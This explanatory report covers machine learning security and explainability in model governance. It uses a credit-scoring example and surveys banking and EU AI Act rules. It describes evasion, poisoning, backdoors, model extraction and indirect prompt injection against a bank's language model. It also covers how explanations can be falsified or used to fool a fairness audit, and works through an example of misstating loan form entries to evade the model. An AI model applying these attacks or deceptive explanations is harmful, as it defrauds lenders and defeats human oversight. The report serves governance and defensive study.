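# Machine learning security and model explainability in model governance

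## Basic terms of model governance, attack and explanation

Model governance is the set of policies, roles, tests and records an organisation uses to control a model from design to retirement. Banks developed a strict form, model risk management, which relies on independent validation and ongoing monitoring. Machine learning models, which derive their rules from data, are harder to govern this way for two reasons. Attackers can manipulate such a model through the data it learns from or the inputs it receives, sometimes without breaking into any computer. The model's rules are also often too complex for anyone to tell from them why it made a decision, so the organisation needs explainability, which is the capacity to give a specified audience a usable account of why a model produced an output.

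The running example is a credit-scoring model at an imaginary bank. The model takes facts about an applicant, such as income, existing debts, repayment history and the amount requested, and estimates the probability that they will default. The bank lends if the estimate is below a cut-off.

### From data collection to retirement

*SoK* (Chandrasekaran, Jia and colleagues, 2021) divides a model's life into data collection, cleaning, training, testing, serving and retirement. "SoK" is short for "systematization of knowledge", a kind of survey common in computer security. The bank begins by gathering records of its past loans and their outcomes. It observes repayment only for loans it granted, so it doesn't know how rejected applicants would have behaved. Cleaning removes faulty records and turns the rest into features. In training, an algorithm adjusts the model's parameters to reduce its error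 on past loans. In testing, the bank measures the model's error on loans it held back from training, assuming that future applicants will resemble past ones. Serving means running the model on live applications, often in different software from the one that trained it.

*Beyond Explainability*, a 2018 guide by Burt, Shirrell and colleagues, published by the data company Immuta and the nonprofit Future of Privacy Forum, offers a useful template for the roles in model governance. Data owners look after the loan records. Data scientists build and maintain the model, and domain experts, here the lending staff, explain the problem to them. Validators, usually data scientists from outside the project, review and approve the work for technical accuracy, and governance personnel review and approve it for legal risk. The guide arranges these people in three "lines of defence", a structure adapted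 from US bank supervisory guidance. One line builds and tests the model, another validates it, and another audits it periodically, at least every six months by default. Many organisations also have a committee that approves models. Burt and colleagues prefer that the committee design and audit the process rather than rule on every model, because case-by-case review slows production.

After approval, the bank monitors the model by comparing incoming applications with the training data, to catch drift in the population, and comparing the scores with a baseline from training. Alerts go to the data owner and the data scientists, and the bank keeps them so that later reviewers can see who responded and how. The documentation should state from the outset how to withdraw the model and what would replace it. Burt and colleagues scale these controls to the consequences of error, so a film recommender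 can carry more unknown risk than a medical model. A credit model should be controlled almost as strictly as a medical one.

### Attacks by stage, knowledge and capability

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they know, what they can change and what they want. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) provides a common vocabulary for writing threat models. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published this taxonomy as voluntary guidance. An attacker may want to make a system unavailable, make it produce wrong outputs, or extract private information. For generative models, the taxonomy adds a fourth goal, misuse, in which the attacker bypasses the limits an owner has placed on outputs.

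An attacker's knowledge ranges from white-box, where the attacker knows the training data, architecture and settings, to black-box, where the attacker can do little more than submit inputs and read the outputs. For a bank's loan model, an employee with the model file and the loan records has close to white-box knowledge. Someone filling in the bank's online form has black-box access, and a rival lender who knows which features lenders normally use is somewhere in between. White-box attackers are rare, but testers assume them to find the worst case.

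An evasion attack targets a model in use. The attacker alters an input, usually slightly, so that the model gives a wrong output. The altered input is called an adversarial example. A white-box attacker can calculate which change moves the output most, while a black-box attacker has to estimate it from repeated queries. The taxonomy by Vassilev and colleagues reports that recent techniques typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A public web service might allow that many, but a loan application form should not. Adversarial examples also transfer between models, so an attacker can prepare them on a substitute model. Much of this research used images, where any pixel can change a little. A loan applicant has less freedom, because a date of birth is fixed and the debt ratio has to agree with the debts and the income. Research on network-security classifiers, which face similar constraints,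 found that attacks designed for images produce impossible inputs. Such constraints make a credit model harder to evade but do not rule evasion out, and the taxonomy cites published evasion attacks on financial models.

Poisoning happens earlier, while the model is learning or while a supplier is preparing a component of it. An attacker can insert or modify records if they control part of the training data, or tamper with the model itself if they control its parameters. Crude poisoning lowers overall performance and tends to show up in ordinary accuracy figures. Targeted poisoning changes the result for a few chosen cases and is much harder to detect. A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present, so a test on ordinary held-back loans may not reveal it. To plant and use one, an attacker usually needs control of some training data and, later, of the inputs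 that carry the trigger, though control of the training code can replace control of the data. The attack also depends on how much the attacker can influence the labels. The bank's labels, repaid or defaulted, come from its own ledger, so an outsider has far less influence over them than an employee who can edit the training table.

Model extraction means building a copy of a model from its answers to queries. Vassilev and colleagues report proofs that exact extraction is impossible and that even a functionally equivalent copy is computationally prohibitive, while Chandrasekaran and colleagues consider extraction inevitable for any reasonably accurate model. These results are compatible because they concern different standards of success. The proofs rule out a guaranteed perfect copy, but an attacker usually needs only a close one. Attackers often use the copy to prepare a later evasion attempt,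 because it gives them near white-box knowledge of the original model.

Membership inference means finding out whether a particular record was in the training data, and it also needs only queries. Models tend to fit the records they trained on better than new ones, so a widely used method is to guess "member" when the model's error on a record falls below a threshold. For the credit model, a correct guess reveals that a named person once borrowed from the bank. Differential privacy, a technique that adds calibrated noise during training, puts a mathematical bound on the success of such guesses. It protects only the training data, so it gives no guarantee against model extraction. Anyone who lists differential privacy as a control in a governance record therefore has to name the attack it is meant to stop.

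The remaining attack, prompt injection, does not affect a model that reads only numbers and categories. It becomes relevant when the bank adds a language model, for example to summarise payslips and letters for a loan officer. A language model receives instructions and data through the same channel, so text in a document can act as a command and make the model depart from its intended use. In direct injection, the user supplies the text. In indirect injection, a third party plants it in material the model will later read, and the user is often the victim. Existing defences do not stop every technique. Vassilev and colleagues suggest that designers assume injection is possible wherever a model reads untrusted text, and limit what the model can do as a result.

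The taxonomy does not cover conventional hacking, which it leaves to other frameworks, or recommend an acceptable level of risk. It also notes that widely used machine learning algorithms have no security proofs like those in cryptography, and that many defences are used because they appear to work. A validator can record which attacks the bank tried and how the model performed, but cannot certify that the model is secure against untested attacks.

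### Explanations and their audiences

Applicants, validators, supervisors and security analysts have different questions about the same model. A rejected applicant wants to know which facts counted against them in one decision, whether those facts are right, and what they could change. A validator needs to know how the model works as a whole, including which features most affect its output and whether postcode is acting as a proxy for ethnicity. Burt and colleagues recommend two simple checks for this purpose, removing one feature at a time and altering sensitive features to see whether the output changes.

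An external supervisor needs evidence that does not depend on the bank's own claims. Chandrasekaran and colleagues contrast audits with access to code, internals and logs with audits that can only query the model, and conclude that "a model should never be separated from its logs". The security analyst starts from an unusual application or series of queries and wants to know which features produced the score and whether the pattern looks like tampering.

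Some models need no separate explanation method because a trained reader can follow the calculation from input to score. Examples are points-based scorecards, logistic regressions with few features and small decision trees. Burt and colleagues accept that greater accuracy often means giving up this clarity, but they ask that the choice be deliberate and documented from the start.

For more complex models, the bank uses post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces after training. Three common ones are feature attributions, which assign each input feature a share of the output.

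LIME (local interpretable model-agnostic explanations) generates many slightly altered copies of one application and runs the model on all of them. It then fits a simple linear model to the results, giving more weight to the copies closest to the original, and uses the linear model's coefficients as the explanation.

SHAP, or Shapley additive explanations, uses a formula from game theory for dividing a payout among players. For each feature, it compares the model's output with and without that feature across the possible combinations of the other features, and takes a weighted average of the differences. These averages add up to the difference between the output being explained and the model's average output. The number of combinations doubles with every added feature, so practical versions sample them or use the structure of particular models to simplify the calculation.

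Gradient maps use the derivative of the output with respect to each input, which measures how fast the output would change if that input changed by a tiny amount. For a neural network, one backward pass through the layers gives all the derivatives. The method requires access to the model's internals and does not work on decision trees, whose output changes in steps.

A counterfactual explanation is a statement of what would have had to differ in the input for the decision to change, for example a smaller loan or one fewer missed payment. To compute it, a program searches for the input closest to the applicant's own that the model would approve, ideally changing only what the applicant can change.

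These explanations can be clear and still mislead. Faithfulness is how closely an explanation matches what the model computes, and each method can fall short of it in a different way. LIME's linear model is an approximation that depends on how the altered copies are chosen. SHAP values depend on what the program substitutes for a "missing" feature. A gradient describes how the output responds to very small changes in the input and may poorly predict its response to large ones. A counterfactual can be correct, but it is usually one of many, and whoever runs the search decides which one the applicant sees.

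### How governance joined security to explanation

*Beyond Explainability* opens by asking how anyone can govern a technology that its creators cannot fully explain. Where full explanation is impossible, it recommends documenting the objectives, data, tests and trade-offs, and having independent people check them. Its main text covers the dangers of bias, poor data, drift and feedback loops between models, but does not discuss attackers.

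By 2021, work on model governance included attackers. Chandrasekaran and colleagues list adversaries among the parties to governance, alongside the end user, the model's owner and builder, the data collector and the regulator, and describe their interactions as a game in which each party pursues its own goals. They treat poisoning, evasion and membership inference as governance risks, to be handled with audits and logs as well as technical defences. The model's owner can also act as an adversary. The survey cites work showing that an owner can use an interpretable stand-in for the model to get past a fairness audit. An organisation can therefore use its explanations to deceive, and the three lines of defence do little to address this if all three report to the same management.

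More recent surveys treat the pairing as settled. In *Never compromise with vulnerabilities*, Jiang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) group adversarial vulnerability and interpretability under "intrinsic security". They call for threat modelling and adversarial testing before deployment, and for monitoring attack success afterwards. This grouping does not establish that one property affects the other. Vassilev and colleagues do list a trade-off between explainability and adversarial robustness, but they consider the full character of such trade-offs an open research problem.

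### Three interactions between attacks and explanations

Attackers can falsify explanations. An attacker may alter an input so that the feature attribution changes but the prediction stays the same. *eXIAA* (2025) traces this type of attack to work from 2019. *Autonomous Cyber Resilience via a Co-Evolutionary Arms Race* (2025) raises a worse case for operators of physical infrastructure, in which one altered input causes both a wrong output from the detection model and a misleading SHAP or LIME explanation. The operator then sees a plausible reason for a wrong answer and may trust that answer more than if there were no explanation.

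Explanations can aid attacks. A counterfactual explanation, which shows a rejected applicant what change would reverse the decision, also shows an attacker where the cut-off lies. *SoK* (2026), a survey of privacy attacks that work through explanations, identifies six such uses, including guiding the next query, supplying extra training signal for a copied model and providing a statistic that separates members of the training data from non-members. It does not label any explanation method safe or unsafe in itself, because exposure depends on the deployment and on who receives the output. Blurring a counterfactual hides some of the boundary but gives the applicant worse advice. Attackers can also use explainability techniques during training, as in the poisoning attacks on malware classifiers that Vassilev and colleagues describe.

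Explanations can also help find attacks. One early method for inspecting image classifiers used explanations to pick out features that differ between clean and backdoored models, then looked for outliers. Later backdoors have made this harder. Vassilev and colleagues warn that inspection methods generally assume a fixed trigger, while newer triggers can vary with the input or consist of meaningful content. For language models, they cite early work that uses interpretability (the study of a model's internal computations) to detect anomalous inputs, and proposals to use it to identify backdoors.

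## What laws and supervisors require on security and explanation

Rules on model security and explanation differ in how binding they are. A statute or an EU regulation creates duties that a court can enforce. Supervisory guidance describes what examiners regard as sound practice, and its force depends on how the supervisor treats a bank that ignores it. A toolkit for supervisors does not bind firms, but firms read it to learn which questions to expect. The imaginary bank with the credit-scoring model would encounter all of these if it lent in several countries.

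### US banking guidance

SR 11-7 was the main US guidance on model risk management from 2011 to 2026, and much of the field's vocabulary comes from it. The Federal Reserve developed it with the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks. The Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), which insures deposits and supervises many smaller banks, adopted it in 2017. SR 11-7 called for "effective challenge", meaning critical review by people with the expertise, independence and standing to get a model changed. It divided validation into evaluating conceptual soundness, monitoring the model continuously, and comparing its outputs with real outcomes, and it recommended reviewing every model at least once a year. The guidance dealt with error and misuse, and was issued two years before researchers first described adversarial examples in neural networks in 2013.

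The three agencies replaced SR 11-7 on 17 April 2026. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), numbered SR 26-2, keeps effective challenge and the same parts of validation but drops the annual review. It also has much less force, because it "does not set forth enforceable standards or prescriptive requirements" and non-compliance will not lead to supervisory criticism. The FDIC's *Agencies Revise the Interagency Model Risk Management Guidance* (2026) is slightly narrower, stating that non-compliance "alone" will not lead to criticism. A footnote in the joint text supports the narrower reading, since the agencies may still act on violations of law, or on unsafe or unsound practices, that stem from poor management of model risk.

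The guidance applies mainly to banks with more than $30 billion in total assets. It applies to smaller banks only if they have significant exposure to model risk, because of the number or complexity of their models or because they do more than traditional community banking. It defines a "model" as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into estimates, which includes the credit-scoring model. How rigorously the bank should test a model depends on its materiality, a combination of the model's purpose and the amount of business that depends on its output. A model that decides most of a bank's consumer loans would be highly material. For an immaterial model, the bank may do little more than list it and watch for changes.

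A footnote in SR 26-2 excludes generative and agentic AI as "novel and rapidly evolving". Agentic systems carry out tasks, such as changing a record or sending a payment, with little supervision. At the imaginary bank, the guidance covers the scoring model but not the language model that summarises payslips for the loan officer. It therefore doesn't cover prompt injection, and the agencies leave controls on the language model to the bank's general risk management.

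SR 26-2 mentions explanation in only one phrase. Validators assess a model's conceptual soundness partly by examining the theory behind it, but the agencies accept that "interpretability measures or benchmarking to other models" may be more practical for some models. For example, a validator who cannot derive a large ensemble of decision trees from economic theory may instead examine which features drive its scores. The phrase applies only to validators, and the agencies do not name a method or set a standard for how accurately an explanation must reflect the model.

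SR 26-2 does not mention adversarial attacks. The tests it lists include trying the model on held-back data and on data from a later period, comparing alternative assumptions, and assessing the quality of inputs. None of them involves an opponent who chooses the inputs. Monitoring covers changes in products, clients and market conditions. The section on vendors notes that a supplier may withhold code and data, but not that someone may have tampered with the component before delivery. A validator could still ask for adversarial tests as part of effective challenge, but an examiner who wanted them could not cite a sentence in the guidance that calls for them.

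The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the new text, also rescinds the agency's 1997 examination guidance on credit scoring and the model risk booklet in its examiners' handbook. In it, the OCC promised that the agencies would issue a request for information on model risk and banks' use of AI, including generative and agentic systems, "in the near future". Such a request gathers comments and imposes no duties. A June Reuters report, published by CNA as *Exclusive-US bank regulators ramp up scrutiny of AI use at financial companies*, described the request as still planned, and the agencies do not appear to have published it by early December 2026. The FDIC did issue its own request, described in FedScoop's *FDIC mulling changes to IT examination program as AI threats grow*, but it concerns examinations of banks' information technology and does not replace the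 joint request on models. Among many other subjects, the FDIC asks how examiners should assess the response to AI threats.

The OCC has separately said more about attacks on AI systems. Goodwin's *OCC Report Signals AI Governance Guidance Is on the Horizon* (2026), a law firm's note on the agency's spring risk report, quotes the OCC as listing both lack of explainability and data poisoning among the governance challenges of advanced AI. On 4 November 2026, the agency released a framework for examiners assessing generative and agentic AI. According to the National Law Review's *OCC's New AI Supervisory Framework*, the framework covers prompt injection, data and model poisoning, model extraction and leakage of sensitive information. It also includes testing controls and keeping enough records to reconstruct an AI system's significant actions. The OCC states that the framework creates no new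 requirements or expectations, and that banks need not use it to assess themselves.

The OCC has a list of attacks for the systems that SR 26-2 excludes, but the guidance for conventional machine learning, which has been open to poisoning and extraction for longer, contains no such list. Examinations may fill part of the gap. The June Reuters report cited unnamed sources who said that examiners were asking banks to map their use of AI in lending and to describe controls such as "kill switches", which shut a system down. *Banking watchdogs ramp up AI scrutiny as stability fears mount, sources say* (Khaleej Times, 2026), also a Reuters story with unnamed sources, reported that by October the questions also covered whether banks could track and audit the decisions of AI agents. Such questions can influence a bank's behaviour, but they don't give it a published standard to test against.

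### India, Britain, Canada and the securities supervisors

The Reserve Bank of India proposed a more specific approach. Its press release of 24 June, *RBI issues draft ‘Guidance on Regulatory Principles for Model Risk Management’* (2026), lists commercial and co-operative banks, non-bank lenders and credit information companies among the firms covered. According to the news site Rediff, the draft instructs these firms to test AI models under edge cases, abnormal inputs, manipulation attempts and adversarial conditions. For AI systems that deal with customers, it also calls for protection against prompt injection, limits on how long a system retains conversation context, and detection of unusual patterns of use.

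The same draft also called for explainability, human oversight and disclosure to customers, according to the Data Security Council of India (DSCI, 2026). Firms would have to tell people when they were dealing with an AI system, describe its limitations and offer a human alternative on request. The draft would thus have covered both adversarial testing and explanation in one model risk framework for lenders, which SR 26-2 does not do.

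The Reserve Bank issued the final version on 3 December 2026, and it is considerably looser than the draft. Mint's *RBI makes bank boards accountable for AI model risks, allows more flexibility* reports that the text is "in the nature of Guidance" and has no implementation timeline. The Reserve Bank dropped the fixed ten-year record-keeping period and declined to set uniform standards for validation, documentation or kill switches. Boards must still approve a model risk policy, and lenders remain accountable for models they buy. Lenders should arrange their own validation even when the supplier provides a certificate, according to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems* (2026).

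It is unclear whether the final text kept the draft's adversarial tests. Kumari (2026), in *RBI eases third-party model validation norms, sets additional AI safeguards*, reports that a lender without access to a supplier's model may validate it by benchmarks, by back-testing, and by assessing the stability and robustness of its outputs. "Robustness" here could mean resistance to an attacker or simply steady performance on noisy data. Kumari also describes measures to address "limitations in explainability" for models that generate content or take actions. The accounts by Kumari, Mint and EconoTimes do not mention manipulation attempts or prompt injection. The press accounts also differ on who approves high-risk models. Kumari reports that a committee of senior managers does, while EconoTimes reports that a committee of the board does. Until a lender has checked the final text, it should treat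 the draft's adversarial testing as a proposal.

The UK counterpart is SS1/23, a supervisory statement from the Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises banks. It took effect in May 2024 for banks permitted to use internal models to calculate their capital requirements. It sets expectations rather than rules, but a named senior manager is accountable for meeting them. Its five principles cover model identification and classification, governance, development and use, independent validation, and measures to limit model risk. A bank considers a model's interpretability and explainability when judging its complexity, which affects how closely the bank controls it. None of the principles is specifically about attacks on models, and British banks handle most security questions under separate rules on operational resilience.

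Guideline E-23, from Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions, takes effect on 1 May 2027. It is also guidance, but it applies to insurers and other federally regulated institutions as well as banks, and it expressly covers AI and machine learning. Under the guideline, institutions consider explainability, among other matters, when developing a model. The same office addresses cyber attacks mainly in another guideline, B-13. In both countries, then, a bank's model validators and its security staff may each meet their own supervisor's expectations without working together to test a model against attack.

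The International Organization of Securities Commissions (IOSCO), whose members regulate securities markets, published a toolkit in 2026 for supervisors of firms that use AI. The toolkit does not bind firms, but securities supervisors can use it to decide what to ask them. A summary on the legal site Mondaq lists cybersecurity, malicious use, model risk management and transparency among the areas supervisors may examine. The toolkit also gives a security reason for explainability, a reason that the banking texts mostly lack. IOSCO warns that hard-to-interpret systems may make it harder to notice unintended behaviour and find the root causes of an incident. It also highlights agentic AI systems that have access to sensitive data, receive malicious material from outside or can communicate externally.

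### The EU AI Act

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly. Its strictest requirements apply to high-risk systems, which include those that evaluate people's creditworthiness but not those that detect financial fraud. Most of the duties fall on the provider, which develops a system or puts it on the market, and some fall on the deployer, which uses it. The imaginary bank is both, because it built its own model for its own lending.

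An amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed the high-risk requirements. For credit scoring and the other uses the Act lists by field, the start moved from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, it moved to 2 August 2028. A system already in use before its start date generally has to meet the requirements only if its design later changes significantly.

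| Article | Who owes the duty | To whom | Main duty | Start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13 | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployer | Information for interpreting and using the system | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
| 14 | Provider, through the system's design | The people overseeing the system, and those it affects | Means of effective human oversight | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
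| 15 | Provider of a high-risk system | Deployers and affected people | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | 2 December 2027 for credit scoring |
| 55 | Provider of a general-purpose model with systemic risk | The public, under the European Commission's supervision | Adversarial testing, risk mitigation and cybersecurity | 2 August 2025 |
| 86 | Deployer of a listed high-risk system | A person adversely affected by a decision | Explanation of the system's role and the decision's main elements | Depends on the high-risk classification |

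Article 13 requires a provider to design the system so that a deployer can interpret its output and use it appropriately, and to supply instructions for use. The instructions must state the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity the provider tested, and foreseeable circumstances that could reduce them. Where applicable, they must also describe the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output. The phrase "where applicable" means that a provider does not have to attach SHAP or any other explanation method to every model.

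Under Article 14, the people who oversee a system must be able to understand its limits, notice anomalies, interpret its output correctly, and override or stop it. They must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's answer. Interpretation tools, such as a list of features shown to a loan officer beside each score, count towards meeting these requirements.

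Article 15, as published on the European Commission's *Article 15* page, requires an "appropriate level of accuracy, robustness, and cybersecurity" throughout a system's lifecycle. Paragraph 4 covers errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment. Paragraph 5 covers attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter the system's use, outputs or performance. Where appropriate, the provider's measures must prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, the poisoning of pre-trained components, adversarial examples, confidentiality attacks and "model flaws". No other binding text discussed here names machine learning attacks in such detail.

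The Act and machine learning researchers use "robustness" and "cybersecurity" differently. In *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025) distinguish the Act's two terms by cause. "Robustness" in paragraph 4 covers unintentional disturbances, such as a recession that makes the bank's new applicants unlike past ones. Researchers study this as non-adversarial robustness. "Cybersecurity" in paragraph 5 covers deliberate interference, including the evasion attacks that researchers study as adversarial robustness. An engineer looking for the requirements on adversarial examples will therefore find them under "cybersecurity", not "robustness". Nolte and colleagues trace the mismatch to the Act's history. The EU's 2019 ethics guidelines placed resistance to attack under "technical robustness", the Commission's first draft moved it to cybersecurity,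 and a recital still uses "robustness" in the older sense.

The AI Act assigns accidents to robustness, which conflicts with the earlier EU Cybersecurity Act, where the definition of a cyber threat is broad enough to include them. This definition affects what a certificate under the Cybersecurity Act proves, because a provider that holds one can still use it to show compliance with the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, as far as the certificate covers them.

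How secure a system must be is also debatable. Paragraph 4 requires systems to be "as resilient as possible" against faults, whereas paragraph 5 requires them only to be "resilient" against attacks, with measures suited to the circumstances and risks. Nolte and colleagues infer a slightly lower standard for attacks, reasoning that a provider controls its own errors better than it controls outsiders. The inference is plausible, but it rests on a three-word difference in wording. For both kinds of threat, the Act's general rules refer to the state of the art and accept some residual risk. A provider therefore does not have to make evasion impossible, but no article states how often an attack may succeed.

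Measuring robustness is also difficult. Researchers often measure it as the difference between a model's accuracy on ordinary data and its accuracy on altered data, so the result depends on how accuracy is defined. Suppose that 5% of the bank's applicants would default, and that a useless model approves everyone. It is right 95% of the time on ordinary applications, and equally often on manipulated ones if the attacker changes inputs but not who repays. The gap is zero, so the model counts as perfectly robust. A metric based on how many defaulters the model catches would expose the problem. Article 15 leaves the choice of metric to the provider, and Nolte and colleagues ask for standards and Commission guidelines to direct that choice. The European standards that should settle such questions are still in draft.

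The Act regulates whole systems, but most machine learning research tests models. A system also includes databases, interfaces, and software that processes inputs and outputs. Nolte and colleagues argue that the provider must assess each component and then combine the results. If an outsider could alter the applicant's repayment history before it reached the bank's model, it would not be enough for the model to resist evasion in the laboratory.

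The Act leaves several other terms undefined. It requires performance to be "consistent" over the "lifecycle", for example, and Nolte and colleagues suggest this could mean low variance in a performance metric over time. "Model flaws" has no settled meaning in machine learning. It could mean coding errors, but Nolte and colleagues read it as weaknesses that make an attack possible, because the phrase follows a list of attacks. To identify "AI specific vulnerabilities", they suggest asking whether the vulnerability would disappear if a model with hand-written rules replaced the AI model. Membership inference against the bank's model would disappear, since hand-written rules have no training data. A forged payslip would deceive either model, so forgery is an ordinary vulnerability of the lending system.

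The paragraph on robustness mentions organisational measures, such as staff training or separation of duties, but the one on cybersecurity does not, so it is unclear whether providers have to adopt them against attackers. This matters because restricting who can edit the training table, a safeguard against poisoning by employees, is partly an organisational control. Other EU laws, including the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), do require organisational security measures, so the omission has less practical effect.

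The paragraph on robustness also has a rule on feedback loops, in which a model's outputs affect its later inputs, but the rule covers only systems that keep learning in use. The bank's model may have this problem even if it is fixed between training runs, because it learns only from loans the bank granted. Nolte and colleagues argue that the general duty of accuracy may still require the provider to address it.

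Article 55 applies to the small group of providers whose general-purpose models are classed as having systemic risk. A general-purpose model, such as a large language model, can perform tasks beyond those its developers trained it for. The Act presumes systemic risk when training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations, and the Commission can also designate smaller models. Providers of these models must carry out and document adversarial testing and maintain "an adequate level of cybersecurity protection". Nolte and colleagues find no matching duty of robustness against accidental disturbance, and note that "adequate" might mean less than the "appropriate" level in Article 15. Several language versions, including the French and German, use a single word for both, which weakens that argument. If the bank places such a model inside a high-risk lending system, the provider's tests do not fulfil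 the bank's own duties under Article 15.

### Individual rights to reasons

A person refused a loan has separate rights. In the EU, these come mainly from the GDPR, which has applied since May 2018 and binds the organisation that controls the personal data. Article 22 restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. When it allows such decisions under a contract or with explicit consent, the person can obtain human intervention, state their view and contest the decision. Article 15 of the GDPR (unrelated to Article 15 of the AI Act) gives people access to their data and, for these automated decisions, to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

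The EU Court of Justice explained what that means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22), decided on 27 February 2025. A mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the customer was entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles actually applied to their data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would satisfy this. The Court suggested it might be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to a counterfactual explanation and carries the same risk of exposing the cut-off.

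The company had invoked trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that does so must give the disputed information to a data protection authority or a court, which weighs the competing interests case by case. National law cannot impose a blanket ban on access whenever a trade secret is at stake. A similar procedure could help a lender that fears attackers more than competitors, since the authority could see the full logic while the applicant received a less revealing explanation. The judgment did not decide how to weigh the interests when a company objects that an explanation would help people evade the model.

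Article 86 of the AI Act also gives people significantly and adversely affected by a decision the right to obtain from the deployer "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and the decision's main elements. The right can apply when a human makes the final decision based on the system's output, so it covers cases that Article 22 of the GDPR may not. It does not apply where other EU law already provides the same right. Article 86 is outside the chapter on high-risk requirements but relies on that chapter to define which systems are high-risk, so a loan applicant is unlikely to be able to use the right with confidence before December 2027.

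US credit applicants have an older and more specific right to an explanation. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, require a creditor that refuses a completed application to notify the applicant within 30 days. The notice must give the specific principal reasons for the refusal or tell the applicant how to request them. These duties already apply to creditors of all sizes, and the exclusions in SR 26-2 do not affect them. If a credit score from a reporting agency contributed to the refusal, the Fair Credit Reporting Act also requires the creditor to disclose the score and the main factors that lowered it.

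The official commentary on Regulation B describes two ways a creditor can choose the reasons, and it permits others. The creditor can compare the applicant's points on each factor with the average for applicants at or just above the passing score, or with the average for all applicants, and report the factors with the largest shortfalls. Both methods are simple forms of feature attribution, and the choice of baseline can change the reasons, as it can with SHAP. The creditor must name factors it actually used, but it need not explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A US notice that cites "income insufficient for amount of credit requested" therefore discloses less about the cut-off than a statement of what change would have reversed the decision.

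The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau addressed complex models in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that a creditor must give specific reasons however complicated its algorithm is. In 2023 it added that ticking the closest item on a sample form is not enough if the item does not reflect the real reason. Circulars set out the bureau's view of the law and do not create duties, and in May 2025 the bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents. Lenders should not rely on the circulars for compliance in any case, because the duty to give specific reasons comes from the statute and Regulation B, neither of which has an exception for complex models.

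### Whether an explanation has to withstand attack

None of these texts expressly requires explanations to resist manipulation, though the AI Act comes closest. An attack can change a feature attribution without changing the score, for example to hide the influence of postcode. Article 15 protects a system's "outputs" against unauthorised third parties, and an explanation that the system generates for a loan officer is arguably an output. The same article describes adversarial examples as inputs meant to make the model "make a mistake", which may not cover this attack because the score is unchanged. But the article's list of attacks is not exhaustive, so the altered attribution could still fall under the general duty.

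The argument is stronger if the explanation tool is part of the system. On Nolte and colleagues' reading, the provider has to assess each component, and a tool that processes the model's outputs for display seems to be one, though they do not apply their reading to explanations. Article 14 also supports the argument. If the loan officer relies on the attribution to notice a faulty score, someone who can falsify it can defeat the oversight that the provider had to build in. Both articles are harder to apply to a separate explanation tool that a bank runs months later for an audit.

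Article 15 does not cover a provider that misleads people about its own model, because the provider is not an unauthorised third party. Individual rights to an explanation are more useful here. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* requires an explanation of the procedure actually applied, and Regulation B requires the creditor's real reasons, so a false explanation can breach the duty whoever falsified it. But these rights apply after the decision, and an applicant usually cannot compare the stated reasons with the model. When a company claims trade secrets, the EU ruling provides for disclosure to an authority or court, which at least lets someone outside the company make that comparison.

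The tests in the Indian draft concerned how models perform under attack. SR 26-2 treats interpretability measures as evidence for validators but does not address how easily someone could distort that evidence. A validator can test for such distortion under effective challenge, but the bank would have to decide how far an attribution may shift while the score stays the same, because neither supervisor sets a limit.

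## Why explanations and attacks depend on the same properties of a model

Explanations and attacks both use how a model's output responds to changes in its input. Someone explaining why an application was refused needs to know which facts moved the score, and so does someone trying to reverse the refusal dishonestly. A model with three features is small enough to show the whole overlap. Larger models add a difficulty because their response to the same change can differ sharply between two almost identical applicants.

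### One credit score and three uses of its weights

Suppose the bank scores applicants with the formula

z = 0.8·x₁ − 0.5·x₂ + 0.3·x₃

where x₁ is income, x₂ is existing debt and x₃ is repayment history, all converted to a common scale. A higher score means a lower estimated risk of default, and the bank approves if z is at least 0. An applicant with the values (0.5, 1.2, 0.4) scores 0.40 − 0.60 + 0.12 = −0.08, so the bank refuses the loan.

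A feature attribution compares the applicant with a baseline. If the baseline is an imaginary applicant with zero for every feature, each feature's share of the score is its weight times the applicant's value, which gives 0.40 for income, −0.60 for debt and 0.12 for repayment history. In a counterfactual explanation, the bank can tell the applicant that lowering debt by 0.16 would have led to approval, because 0.5 × 0.16 = 0.08. In an evasion, someone misstates every entry on the form by 0.05 in the favourable direction. The score rises by 0.05 × (0.8 + 0.5 + 0.3) = 0.08 and also reaches the cut-off, although each entry changes by less than a third as much as the debt in the counterfactual.

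| Use of the weights | Income | Debt | Repayment history | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution, zero baseline | 0.40 | −0.60 | 0.12 | Shares sum to −0.08 |
| Counterfactual explanation (change in input) | 0 | −0.16 | 0 | z = 0, approved |
| Evasion (change in input) | +0.05 | −0.05 | +0.05 | z = 0, approved |

All three rows come from the weights 0.8, −0.5 and 0.3. The attributions also disclose those weights, because applicants know their own values. This applicant can divide the attribution of 0.40 by the value 0.5 to recover the weight 0.8. An explanation of a more complex model usually reveals only its behaviour near one case, so an attacker who wants to copy the model has to collect many explanations.

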